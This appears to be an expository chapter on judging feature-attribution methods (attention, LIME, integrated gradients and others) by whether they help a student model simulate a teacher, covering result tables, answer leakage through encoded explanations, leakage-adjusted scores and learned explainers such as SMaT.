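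When an explanation gives a student no gain, a positive control can narrow down the causes. The experimenter gives the same student, trained the same way on the same amount of data, an explanation already known to be good. If the good explanation helps and the new one does not, the new one is more likely to be at fault, though the student might still be unable to use that kind of explanation. If neither helps, the experiment provides little evidence about the new one. In the question-answering check, multitask learning gained 0.2 points from expert explanations at 2,500 examples, so a zero gain from an automatic method in that setting would be no reason to reject the method.

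## What the test found about attribution methods

Human highlights helped students when the training method suited them, so Pruthi and colleagues moved on to automatic explanations. Their main experiment compared seven attribution methods on the same BERT-base classifier of film reviews:

- LIME works from altered copies of the review, here twice as many as the review has tokens.
- Gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient.
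- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token, so a token also needs a sizeable representation to score highly.
- Integrated gradients moves from a neutral reference input to the actual review in 50 steps and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Layer conductance works out how much the neurons of one layer, here the teacher's first, contribute to the output, and traces this back to the tokens.
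- DeepLIFT compares the review with a neutral reference, here all zeros.
- Attention uses the teacher's own attention weights.

The students were BERT-base, BERT-large, a BiLSTM with attention and a plain BiLSTM. The first three were each trained once with attention regularisation and once with multitask learning. The plain BiLSTM has no attention to regularise, so it used only multitask learning, making seven setups in all. The table gives simulation accuracy in one setup per student. The first three columns used attention regularisation with 2,000 reviews, and the plain BiLSTM used multitask learning with 4,000. The last column averages the ranks that Pruthi and colleagues report for all seven setups. Ranks run from 1 to 10 because they include the three controls. Trivial explanations, which the table omits, averaged 9.2.

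| | BERT-base | BERT-large | BiLSTM with attention | Plain BiLSTM | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.2 | 95.4 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.4 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 93.1 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 5.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 77.3 | 5.9 |
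| Gradient × input | 92.2 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 6.3 |
| Random marks | 92.4 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 |
| No explanations | 92.6 | 93.0 | 82.1 | 71.1 | 8.1 |

Attention ranked first in five of the seven setups, including all four with BERT students, and was close behind the leader in the other two. Integrated gradients and layer conductance usually came next. Pruthi and colleagues call LIME and gradient norm the least effective, although gradient × input has a slightly worse average rank. The four weaker methods are so close together that their order means little. For the BERT-base student with attention regularisation, LIME and both simple gradient methods ranked below no explanations.

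The three leading methods do not mark the same words. Attention shares only 24% of its marked tokens with integrated gradients and 22% with layer conductance. Quite different sets of words can therefore help a student by similar amounts. This is one reason not to assume that the words marked by the best-scoring method are the true basis for a prediction.

The question-answering experiment cannot add to this ranking because it used only one kind of explanation, the teacher's phrase pairs, and compared ways of learning from them. With 4,000 examples from the Natural Questions dataset, attention regularisation added 1.8 points, about a point less than the attention alignment loss. The ranking of attribution methods therefore comes from one teacher and one set of film reviews.

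### Why attention came first

Attention may have ranked first because attention regularisation favours it. This method teaches a student by shifting the student's attention, which can copy a teacher's attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention explanations also did well with multitask learning, and that they helped the plain BiLSTM, which has no attention mechanism and whose accuracy rose by 7 points with 4,000 reviews and by 3.2 with 8,000.

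This shows that attention explanations contain something a student can use in another way, but not that they are the best explanations. For the plain BiLSTM, attention ranked below layer conductance and integrated gradients with 4,000 reviews and ranked first only with 8,000.

The other results point to a different cause. If attention won because of the training route, it should also have won for the BiLSTM with attention under attention regularisation, but there it trailed layer conductance by 0.6 points with 1,000 reviews and 0.9 with 2,000. Across the two BiLSTM students, it led in three of six comparisons and trailed in three. With the BERT students, it beat the next-best method by 0.4 to 1.6 points at every training size and with both training methods. The clear lead therefore appears where the student, like the teacher, is a BERT model. Perhaps similar networks attend to text in similar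 ways, which would make a BERT teacher's attention easy for a BERT student to learn.

An attribution method may score well partly because its output suits the kind of network that learns from it, and a translation experiment supports this idea. To find out why some methods helped their students more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate network to reproduce each method's maps from a sentence and its translation. The better the network identified the three highest-scoring source tokens for each translated token, the more that method's maps had helped the students. The teacher's attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. Two methods that describe the teacher equally accurately could therefore get different scores.

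### How far the ranking depends on the student

Kendall's τ between the rankings averaged 0.52 across setups, as noted earlier, but it varies with what changes between two rankings.

When only the training method changed, the average was 0.64, with values ranging from 0.35 for BERT-base to 0.69 for BERT-large and 0.89 for the BiLSTM with attention. When only the student changed, the average was 0.65 for attention regularisation and 0.47 for multitask learning.

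The τ of 0.95 reported for changes in a student's settings looks too high. Pruthi and colleagues tested four further configurations of the BiLSTM with attention, and the ranks printed in their paper give an average τ of about 0.7. Settings therefore probably matter more than the published figure suggests, though still less than the choice of student.

The share of tokens marked had little effect on which methods ranked highest. With a BERT-base student and 2,000 reviews, attention beat five other attribution methods under both training methods, whether 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the tokens were marked. Integrated gradients came second in seven of the eight comparisons.

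At a τ of 0.52, two setups order about three pairs in four the same way, compared with one in two for unrelated rankings. But some of those pairs include the controls, and setups can easily agree that most methods beat random marks. Among the seven attribution methods alone, the average τ calculated from the printed ranks is about 0.43, or agreement on roughly seven pairs in ten. BERT-large with multitask learning and the plain BiLSTM agree on the order of the seven methods little more often than chance (τ = 0.05).

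The ranking is much more reliable for some of those pairs than for others. Attention ranked above LIME, DeepLIFT and both simple gradient methods in all seven setups, and integrated gradients beat the two simple gradient methods in all seven. Training a student in any one setup would therefore have given the same order for these pairs. Integrated gradients also beat LIME in six setups and tied with it in the other.

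Gradient norm ranked higher than LIME in four setups, lower in two, and tied with it in one. DeepLIFT's rank varied from 2 to 9.5. For comparisons like these, a result from one student is weak evidence of what another student would show, so it makes sense to either train several students or treat the methods as tied.

### Comparison with deletion tests

Researchers more often test attributions by deleting words and watching the teacher's output. Pruthi and colleagues compared their ranking with two such tests, which DeYoung and colleagues had proposed in 2020:

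sufficiency = f_T(x) − f_T(e)

comprehensiveness = f_T(x) − f_T(x \ e)

In these formulas, f_T is the teacher's probability for its predicted label, e is the marked words alone, and x \ e is the review without them. Suppose the teacher gives a review a 95% probability of being negative. If it still gives 89% when it reads only the marked words, sufficiency is 0.06. If it gives 63% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.32. Good explanations should have low sufficiency scores, because the marked words are enough for the prediction, and high comprehensiveness scores, because the prediction depends on them.

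Those example figures are LIME's averages, the best in both tests. Attention, layer conductance and integrated gradients took the next three places in each. Correlations between the student rankings and the two deletion rankings averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.06 (sufficiency and BERT-large with attention regularisation) to 0.76 (sufficiency and the plain BiLSTM).

Much of the disagreement is about LIME. Without it, the same three methods rank at the top in both deletion tests and the student test. Pruthi and colleagues explain LIME's success in deletion tests by noting that it learns from altered copies of a review, and the tests score explanations on similarly altered text. LIME may therefore have an advantage in these tests, much as attention may have one with BERT students.

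Pruthi and colleagues also object to the tests themselves. The teacher learned from complete reviews, so when a review is cut to a tenth of its words, the output may change because the text is unfamiliar, not because important words are missing. The experimenter also has to choose what replaces the deleted input, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice.

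The student test's correlation with the deletion tests is low, at 0.39, but the deletion tests are not a settled standard, and the field's other tests do not agree much better among themselves. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, sufficiency and comprehensiveness agreed with each other only at τ = 0.61. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which these two measures and a third, infidelity, rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the model's output. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness measure and several others, while two further measures did not correlate with any of the rest. These are Spearman correlations, which usually come out higher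 than τ for the same data.

### The same methods in other experiments

Fernandes and colleagues trained an explainer to teach students well and compared it with five fixed ones. The results for the fixed explainers partly retest Pruthi and colleagues' ranking, since they include the same film reviews. They also cover two new tasks. In one, the teacher sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. In the other, it predicts the quality of machine translations, and the students' score is the correlation between their predictions and the teacher's.

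Each cell below gives the change from students without explanations, at the smallest, middle and largest training size. The sizes were 500, 1,000 and 2,000 film reviews; 2,250, 4,500 and 9,000 images; and 2,100, 4,200 and 8,400 translations.

| | Film reviews (points) | Images (points) | Translation quality (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | −0.1, −0.5, −0.1 | −0.2, 0.0, −0.1 | +0.06, +0.08, +0.07 |
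| Gradient × input | +3.1, −2.3, −1.0 | −0.2, 0.0, +0.1 | −0.06, −0.08, −0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.3, −1.7, −0.6 | −0.9, −0.6, −0.2 | −0.08, −0.06, −0.09 |
| Attention, all layers | +1.3, +2.3, +5.2 | +1.4, +0.8, +0.7 | +0.07, +0.05, +0.06 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.8, −0.3, +6.6 | +1.2, +0.6, +0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, −0.01 |

Integrated gradients fared much worse than in Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment experiment, where it improved on the baseline in all fourteen combinations of setup and training size. Here it did so in one of nine, with 500 film reviews. On images, the only gain from any of the three gradient-based methods was 0.1 points, which was within the variation between students.

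Gradient norm, one of the weakest methods in the earlier ranking, was the best fixed explainer for translation quality at the two larger sizes. That result is uncertain at the middle size, where the lower-quartile correlation for its five students was 0.71, below the 0.77 that students reached without explanations.

Several differences in design could explain the reversal on film reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest it happened because they did not cut the explanations down to the top 10% of tokens, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Instead, they turned the raw scores into a distribution with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and trained the student's attention to match it. A softmax depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If a method's scores for a review all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the highest-scoring token gets only about 2% more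 weight than the lowest, and the student learns to attend to everything almost equally. Pruthi and colleagues' cut would have turned the same scores into a clear set of marked words. Attention scores suit a softmax better because a transformer computes its attention weights with one.

Fernandes and colleagues also gave the explanations different weights in training, 5 for attention and 0.2 for the gradient-based methods, which had worked better with small values. They computed integrated gradients in 10 steps instead of 50 to save computing time. Their teacher and students also differed from those of Pruthi and colleagues. Without explanations, their student reached 83.4% with 1,000 reviews, while Pruthi and colleagues' BERT-base student reached 91.5%, so a good explanation had far more room to improve theirs. All of these things changed at once, so nobody can say which one made integrated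 gradients rank lower. The conversion of scores cannot fully explain the lower rank, because gradient norm went through the same softmax and did well on translation quality.

Attention is the only method whose success carried over from one study to the other. Pruthi and colleagues' attention explanations helped in all fourteen of their comparisons, and attention averaged over all layers helped in all nine of Fernandes and colleagues'. But all of Fernandes and colleagues' students learned by matching their own attention to the explanation, and the study had no equivalent of the plain BiLSTM, so it can't rule out that attention explanations benefit from this way of training. Attention also covers several methods, and their results differ. For translation quality, the average over all layers helped at every size, while the last layer alone did not help.

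The choice of teacher can affect an attribution method's result as much as the choice of layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with two translation models as teachers, the small Marian-MT and the much larger mBART. They added each method's map to the attention scores in the student's encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence. For German to English, the attention map raised BLEU by 14.7 points with Marian-MT as the teacher and lowered it by 1.1 with mBART, whose attention puts a lot of weight on the last token of the source sentence. Value zeroing, which blanks out one token's content and measures how much the representations of other tokens change, raised BLEU by 16.0 points with Marian-MT and 17.3 with mBART.

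The ranking of methods also depended on where the maps were inserted in the student. In French-to-English translation, multiplying the maps into the encoder's attention raised the student's score by 28.8 points with attention maps and 13.1 with integrated gradients. When the maps went into the attention that links the translation to the source sentence, integrated gradients raised the score by 4.7 points and attention maps lowered it by 7.2. These students also had the maps at test time, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable with those in the other two papers. The change in ranking is still relevant because every method had the same advantage.

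Poché and colleagues compared ten attribution methods using a prompted simulator instead of a trained student. The simulator is a language model that predicts the teacher's outputs from instructions and examples in its prompt. The resulting ranking was no firmer than with a trained student. LIME came first, but none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant.

Hong and Roth scored verbal descriptions of attributions with both a prompted simulator and a trained student. For descriptions made from fixed templates, the accuracy gains from the two correlated weakly or negatively. Each correlation rests on only six values, from three teachers and two accuracy measures, so it is weak evidence about any particular format. The gains also differed greatly in size. Naming the most influential sentence improved the prompted simulator's exact-match accuracy by 9.9 to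 16.9 points, depending on the teacher, but barely changed the trained student's.

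## How explanations give away the answer

If the admissions committee let the applicant read its letter about each case before she predicted the outcome, she would score perfectly, because a line such as "your grades were below our minimum" reveals the outcome along with the reason. She would do just as well with letters that gave no reasons but began with "Dear" for every acceptance and "Hello" for every rejection, once she noticed the pattern. This kind of answer leakage can distort any test that gives the simulator an explanation of the same input whose output it has to predict.

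### The communication game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, ran a test of this kind. An explainer sees a text and the teacher's label for it, picks a few words from the text, and sends them as a message. A simulator, which they call the layperson, sees only the message and guesses the label. In the main experiments the simulator was a simple linear model that trained on the messages and ignored word order. The score is the communication success rate, the share of texts on which the guess matches the teacher's label:

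success rate = E_x [ 1{ f_S( m(x, f_T(x)) ) = f_T(x) } ]

Here m(x, f_T(x)) is the message. With ten-word messages about IMDb film reviews, the success rate was 67.3% for random words, 86.3% for words chosen by gradient × input, and 93.1% for the words with the most attention. Pruthi and colleagues also found that attention did better than gradients.

In the formula, the teacher's label f_T(x) is both the answer to guess and one of the explainer's inputs, so the explainer can simply send the answer. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of an explainer that picks a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Nearly every review contains both, so the success rate would approach 100%, although the messages would contain no information about how the teacher judges a review. Treviso and Martins chose a simple simulator because a powerful one might do well even with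 bad explanations. But a linear model can learn the punctuation code too, since it needs only one weight for each mark.

A fixed method such as attention cannot adapt its messages to the simulator, so it is unlikely to develop a code for the answer. A code is more likely when the explainer and the simulator train together to raise the success rate, as they did in a further experiment by Treviso and Martins. To guard against this, Treviso and Martins banned 127 common English words from the messages, though any two ordinary words, such as "film" and "movie", could still serve as a code. They also hid the teacher's label from the explainer most of the time.

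To decide how often the explainer should see the label, they tried several probabilities and measured the entropy of the chosen words, which is lower when the same few words recur. The last column below converts the entropy, assuming it is in bits, into the number of equally common words that would produce it.

| Chance that the explainer sees the label | Success rate, film reviews | Entropy | Equivalent number of words |
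|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% | 6.16 | 71 |
| 20% | 98.5% | 6.05 | 66 |
| 50% | 99.7% | 5.63 | 50 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 3.72 | 13 |

For messages made of the words with the most attention, the equivalent number was about 670. The success rate was therefore highest when the explainer had reduced its vocabulary to very few words. Treviso and Martins chose 20%.

In a test with people, two annotators saw only the words chosen as the message for each film review, fewer than three on average. They matched the teacher 96.8% of the time, more often than with any other explainer. The words were probably ones like "good" and "bad", so people could use them as easily as the linear model could.

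The result was very different for natural language inference, where the teacher decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The machine simulator matched the teacher on 93.5% of examples, but people matched it on only 58%, the lowest human score among the eleven kinds of message. This large gap suggests that the machine was reading a code that people could not. The entropy check did not detect the code because the chosen words were about as varied as those of the other explainers.

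### Restating the answer and encoding it

Some explanations openly restate the label. "The reviewer hated this film" does this for a negative review, and so does the single word "awful". Experimenters can hide the class names from the simulator, but at most this blocks open restatement.

Other explanations encode the answer in which words they include. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call these Trojan explanations because they carry information in a way readers would not expect. They studied teachers built from two parts, a selector that highlights some of the words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector reads the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in the highlights. It might highlight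 the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other, use the number of commas or capital letters as a signal, or indicate a particular class by highlighting no telling words.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights could give away a teacher's decision by training another classifier to guess it from the highlights' positions, without the words. For one teacher trained on film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. For FRESH, a design whose selector and predictor are trained separately, it was right only 54.2% of the time. But separate training does not reliably prevent this kind of leak, because on two other datasets FRESH's highlights gave away more than those of a jointly trained teacher.

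Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results do not prove that the predictor uses the signal. Some of the pattern may also come from the reviews themselves. If people tend to put their verdict at the end of a bad review and at the start of a good one, faithful highlights would appear in the same places.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits and allowed the selector to pass on only one pixel. The predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time. One pixel cannot show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, so the selector must have recognised the digit and then picked a pixel whose position stood for it. They also proved that the training objective favours this kind of encoding. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes,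 and the objective penalises each selected feature, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

They also proposed a test in which a code cannot raise the score. It trains a separate evaluator on random selections, in which each feature has a 50% chance of appearing. These selections are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn, and its accuracy reflects only what the visible pixels show. Retraining a model on the features an explanation selects is a common way to test attributions, but the new model can learn the code.

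*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) turns the same idea into a definition. A selector has no label leakage if

p( y | x[s], the selector chose s ) = p( y | x[s] )

where x[s] stands for the values of the selected features. In the digit example, the right-hand side is close to a blind guess, while the left-hand side is nearly certain. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding in a similar way, as predictive power beyond what the values in the explanation provide. On one task, they found that explanations generated by a language model encode.

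Explanations can leak the answer even without a code or an explainer that learns. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution method that explains only the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. Imagine a mixed review with five complaints and five compliments, which the teacher narrowly labels negative. A method that selects evidence for "negative" will mark the five complaints, and a simulator that sees only those will easily guess the label. LIME worked this way in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, where it selected the words that best explained the predicted class.

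Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure in which the selector bases its decision on one word but highlights another. In their example, a fictional reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. A selector could base its decision on "Iran" and highlight "disappointed". The highlight would look sensible and give away the label, but it would mislead readers about what drives the teacher.

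### Adjusting the score for leakage

Rationales leak the answer even more readily than highlighted words do. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked it about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in natural language inference. They did not see this as a fault, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. Throwing out every leaking explanation would discard most of the good ones, so they tried to adjust the score instead.

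Their simulator, a T5 model, trained on the teacher's outputs with either the input or the explanation missing at random. The same simulator could then guess the output from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. For each test example *i*, the adjustment starts from the effect of adding the explanation:

dᵢ = 1{ correct from input and explanation } − 1{ correct from input alone }

This is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An example counts as leaking if the simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of dᵢ among the leaking examples and the average among the others, combined with equal weight:

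adjusted score = ½ ( mean of dᵢ over leaking examples + mean of dᵢ over non-leaking examples )

Equal weights keep the larger group, usually the leaking one, from dominating the score.

But they also give a small group as much influence as a large one. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 explanations only encode the label and that the simulator is right 80% of the time from the input alone. With these explanations it is always right, so the leaking group scores +20 points. The one remaining explanation determines half of the final score.

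| Effect of the one non-leaking explanation | Non-leaking group | Leaking group | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a right guess into a wrong one | −100 | +20 | −40 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | +20 | 10 |
| Turns a wrong guess into a right one | +100 | +20 | 60 |

A single example can therefore move the score by 100 points, and the score is undefined if all 1,000 explanations leak. With one non-leaking example, the score could be high or very low, although Pruthi and colleagues, who raised this objection, say it would be high.

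Hase and colleagues' own results show signs of the problem. On the inference dataset, three of the nine sets of explanations raised the simulator's accuracy above 99.8%, which suggests that nearly all the explanations in those sets leaked the answer. The adjusted scores for these three sets had 95% intervals of ±4.1 to ±4.7 points, compared with ±2 points or less for the other six. A small number of non-leaking explanations would explain the wider intervals.

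More examples would narrow those intervals, but explanations that only encode the answer would still raise the adjusted score. In the example above, if 500 explanations only encode the answer and the other 500 have no effect, the adjusted score is 10 points, although none of them explains anything. A method with real explanations that improved accuracy by 10 points in both groups would get the same score.

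The sorting is also crude. If two labels are equally common, a simulator that reads an empty explanation will guess right about half the time, so about half of the empty explanations will count as leaking. The non-leaking group contains the explanations that led the simulator to guess the wrong label, and many of them will be misleading. One set of explanations on the inference dataset scored −15.8 points after adjustment, which Hase and colleagues traced to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator.

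They also tried sorting the explanations more finely, by how confidently the simulator could guess the output from the explanation alone. With anywhere from 2 to 100 groups, the scores typically changed by less than a point. The result for their data therefore does not depend on using only two groups, but a code still receives credit when the groups are finer.

### Why withholding explanations works

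In Pruthi and colleagues' method, student models see explanations only during training, so explanations that merely encode the label don't help them. For example, the paper's trivial explanations mark the first 10% of tokens in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one. These marks depend only on the review and its label, which the student already has during training, so they add no information. At test time, when the marks would reveal the label, the student doesn't see them.

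The same design penalises a selector that hides the words behind the teacher's prediction. If the teacher reacts to "Iran" but the selector marks "disappointed", a student trained on those marks will be no better at predicting the teacher, because the next review about Iran may express no disappointment.

The table compares trivial and random marks against no explanations, using the smaller of the two training sets in each setup (1,000 reviews for attention regularisation and 4,000 for multitask learning).

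| Student | Training method | No explanations | Trivial marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Attention regularisation | 91.5 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| BERT-large | Attention regularisation | 92.6 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| BiLSTM with attention | Attention regularisation | 78.2 | 68.0 | 78.2 |
| BERT-base | Multitask learning | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| BERT-large | Multitask learning | 93.7 | 93.1 | 94.3 |
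| BiLSTM with attention | Multitask learning | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Plain BiLSTM | Multitask learning | 71.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 |

Trivial marks would have scored 100% in the communication game, but here they lowered accuracy in six of the seven setups, and in 11 of 14 comparisons when the larger training sets are included. Accuracy fell most with attention regularisation, probably because it made students focus on the opening of each review, where the words are no more informative than elsewhere.

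### The awkward case and the random control

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not outperform the control, which is true of the results as a whole but not of the plain BiLSTM student. With 4,000 reviews, trivial marks raised its accuracy by 6.3 points and random marks by 4.7. Their table flags neither gain as statistically significant, although it does flag DeepLIFT's smaller gain of 3.7 points.

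Because this student also had no marks at test time, the gains cannot come from leakage, and a likelier cause is the training itself. To predict trivial marks, the network has to work out the label and express it again at many positions in the text, which gives it extra training on the main task. Random marks don't provide this extra training, so their gain may come only from the steadying effect of predicting any marks. With 8,000 reviews, the gains shrank to 0.6 points for trivial marks and 1.3 for random ones.

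At 4,000 reviews, the real methods LIME, gradient norm, gradient × input and DeepLIFT each raised the plain BiLSTM's accuracy by at least 3.7 points, but all did worse than trivial marks. If they had been compared only with a baseline without explanations, they would have seemed to choose useful words.

Random marks are a better control than trivial marks. They keep everything except the choice of words, while trivial marks also push the student towards a particular part of the review. In the table, random marks helped all four students that used multitask learning, by 0.6 points or less for three of them and by much more for the plain BiLSTM. They helped none of the students that used attention regularisation. Trivial marks are still useful for checking that the test does not reward a code for the answer.

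The comparison with no explanations is still necessary. When the BERT-base student trained with attention regularisation on 1,000 reviews, it scored 91.3% with LIME explanations, 0.7 points better than with random marks but 0.2 points worse than with no explanations. LIME may have chosen better words than chance, but the student would have done about as well without them. A method should beat both baselines before anyone concludes that its explanations help, and random marks should come from several draws so that the baseline does not depend on one lucky selection.

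### What withholding does not stop

Withholding explanations removes the reward for encoding information the student already has, but not the reward for encoding other facts about the teacher, most obviously its confidence. A teacher gives the same label whether it is 51% or 99% sure that a review is negative, so a student trained on labels cannot tell the two cases apart.

An explainer could signal the teacher's confidence by marking early words when it is high and late words when it is low. Encoding a confidence between 50% and 100% to the nearest point takes less than six bits, and the marks on a 200-token review can carry about 90 bits. Jethani and colleagues show that explainers that select features can do this in principle, because each combination of selected features can stand for a different set of probabilities.

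The student would learn which reviews are borderline for the teacher, so it could place its own dividing line more accurately. Engineers often train small models on a large model's probabilities for the same reason. The student would then predict the teacher better, but this simulation gain would be credited to the marked words, even though they had explained nothing.

This can happen without anyone designing a code. Gradient methods commonly use the gradient of log *p*, where *p* is the probability the teacher gives to its predicted label. For a teacher with two labels,

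∂ log p / ∂x = (1 − p) · ∂z / ∂x

where *z* is the log-odds of the predicted label. The factor 1 − p is 0.45 when the teacher is 55% sure and 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Other things being equal, the raw scores are therefore 45 times larger for the uncertain prediction, and a student that receives them can infer the teacher's confidence from their size. Pruthi and colleagues closed this channel when they kept only the top 10% of tokens and discarded the scores. A test that passes on raw scores, or a distribution that depends on their size, leaves it open.

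To keep explanations from leaking the teacher's confidence, an experimenter can give both students the teacher's probabilities instead of its labels. Encoding the confidence in an explanation would then help a student no more than encoding the label does. But the students would no longer be in a position like the applicant's, since she sees only acceptances and rejections.

It is harder to keep rationales from giving away answers because they can describe what the teacher does with other inputs. A good explanation should contain statements like "The teacher also rejects any review that mentions a sequel." A list of the teacher's labels for 500 test reviews would be cheating, but there is no sharp line between the two. Experimenters can at least hide the test inputs from the explainer. This precaution matters more when the explainer is trained to raise the student's score, as in the experiments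 in the next section.

### Tests that still show the explanation

Some researchers still supply explanations at test time. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared attributions that marked single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of phrases. The teachers were BERT and BART models trained on natural language inference and fact-checking. Each student had the same design as its teacher and received inputs with the explanation inserted, both in training and in testing. Explanations that marked pairs of phrases led to the highest scores in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved on students without explanations by up to 7.9 F1 points.

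Sun and colleagues justify this in a footnote. They accept that free-text explanations could leak the predicted label at test time, but argue that theirs only point to parts of the input and so add no information. But the single pixel in the digit experiment also came from the input, and its position was enough to identify the digit. Even if every word in an attribution is already in the text, the choice of words adds information, and that choice comes from a method with access to the teacher.

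A deliberate code is unlikely here, because Sun and colleagues used fixed methods such as attention and integrated gradients, which do not learn to communicate with a student. It is more plausible that the highlighted words openly leak the answer. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so highlighting a pair such as "asleep" and "running" nearly gives away that the sentences contradict each other. The advantage of phrase pairs may therefore come partly from how clearly they reveal the answer. Running the same test with trivial marks would show how much a student can gain from leakage alone. Training a student on the positions of the marks without the words would show how much these particular methods leak.

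Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper as a chapter. The procedure and its justification are unchanged, so the thesis adds no independent evidence that the 7.9-point gain is free of leakage.

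## Training explanations to teach a student

Nobody designed the attribution methods in the last section to teach a student, and the test ranks LIME, gradients and attention without changing the marks they produce. But because a computer can calculate the score, it can also adjust an explainer to raise it. Fernandes and colleagues did this in 2022 with Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), named after the support, or scaffolding, that teachers give pupils while they learn.

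### Two nested loops

SMaT trains a student and an explainer, and leaves the teacher as it is. In the inner loop, the student learns from the teacher's outputs and explanations. In the outer loop, the explainer changes so that the trained student imitates the teacher better on new inputs, without explanations:

inner: θ*(φ) = argmin_θ E_train [ ℓ( f_S(x; θ), f_T(x) ) + β · KL( e_φ(x), a_θ(x) ) ]

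outer: φ* = argmin_φ E_new [ ℓ( f_S(x; θ*(φ)), f_T(x) ) ]

θ stands for the student's parameters and φ for the explainer's. The loss ℓ measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. The KL term, with weight β, penalises differences between the explanation e_φ(x) and the student's own attention a_θ(x). The student also learns which parts of its attention to match, which the formula leaves out. The outer loop uses ℓ instead of simulation accuracy because accuracy changes only when a prediction does, so it gives the explainer no gradient.

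The explanation does not appear in the outer formula, so it can affect the result only through θ*(φ), which is what the student learned from it.

Solving the two formulas exactly would mean training a student to the end after every small change to the explainer. SMaT takes single steps instead:

1. The student takes one training step on the teacher's outputs and explanations.
2. The student takes a second, trial step.
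3. The program measures the trial student's loss on new inputs and adjusts φ to lower it.
4. The program discards the trial step, and the same student continues from step 1.

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new inputs, and g_expl(φ) the gradient of the explanation penalty, both with respect to the student's parameters. Only the penalty depends on φ, so if η is the size of the student's step, the chain rule gives

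∂ℓ_new / ∂φ = −η β · ∂/∂φ [ g_new · g_expl(φ) ]

with g_new held fixed. Lowering the loss means raising the dot product. The explainer therefore moves towards explanations that push the student in the same direction as the new inputs would. The drawback is that an explanation gets credit only for its effect over one step, not over the whole of training.

### A weighted mix of attention heads

A transformer calculates attention many times in parallel, and each calculation is called a head. The film-review teacher had 48 heads and the translation-quality teacher 144. SMaT's explainer learns one weight for each head:

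e_φ(x) = softmax( Σ_h λ_h · s_h(x) ), where λ = sparsemax(φ)

Here s_h(x) lists head *h*'s raw attention scores for the tokens, averaged over the positions the head attends from. The weights λ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Sparsemax sets many of them to exactly zero, which softmax cannot do. The explainer starts as a plain average of all heads and applies the same weights to every input.

The learned explainer needed sparsemax to help its students. With 4,200 translations, they reached a correlation of 0.863 with the teacher, against 0.772 without explanations. When Fernandes and colleagues replaced sparsemax with softmax, the correlation fell to 0.744, which was worse than with no explanations.

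### Large gains on one task

The table compares the learned explainer with the best of the five fixed explainers at each training size. It reports simulation accuracy in per cent for film reviews and images, and correlation with the teacher's scores for translation quality.

| Task | Training examples | No explanations | Best fixed explainer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
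| | 1,000 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| | 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| | 4,500 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

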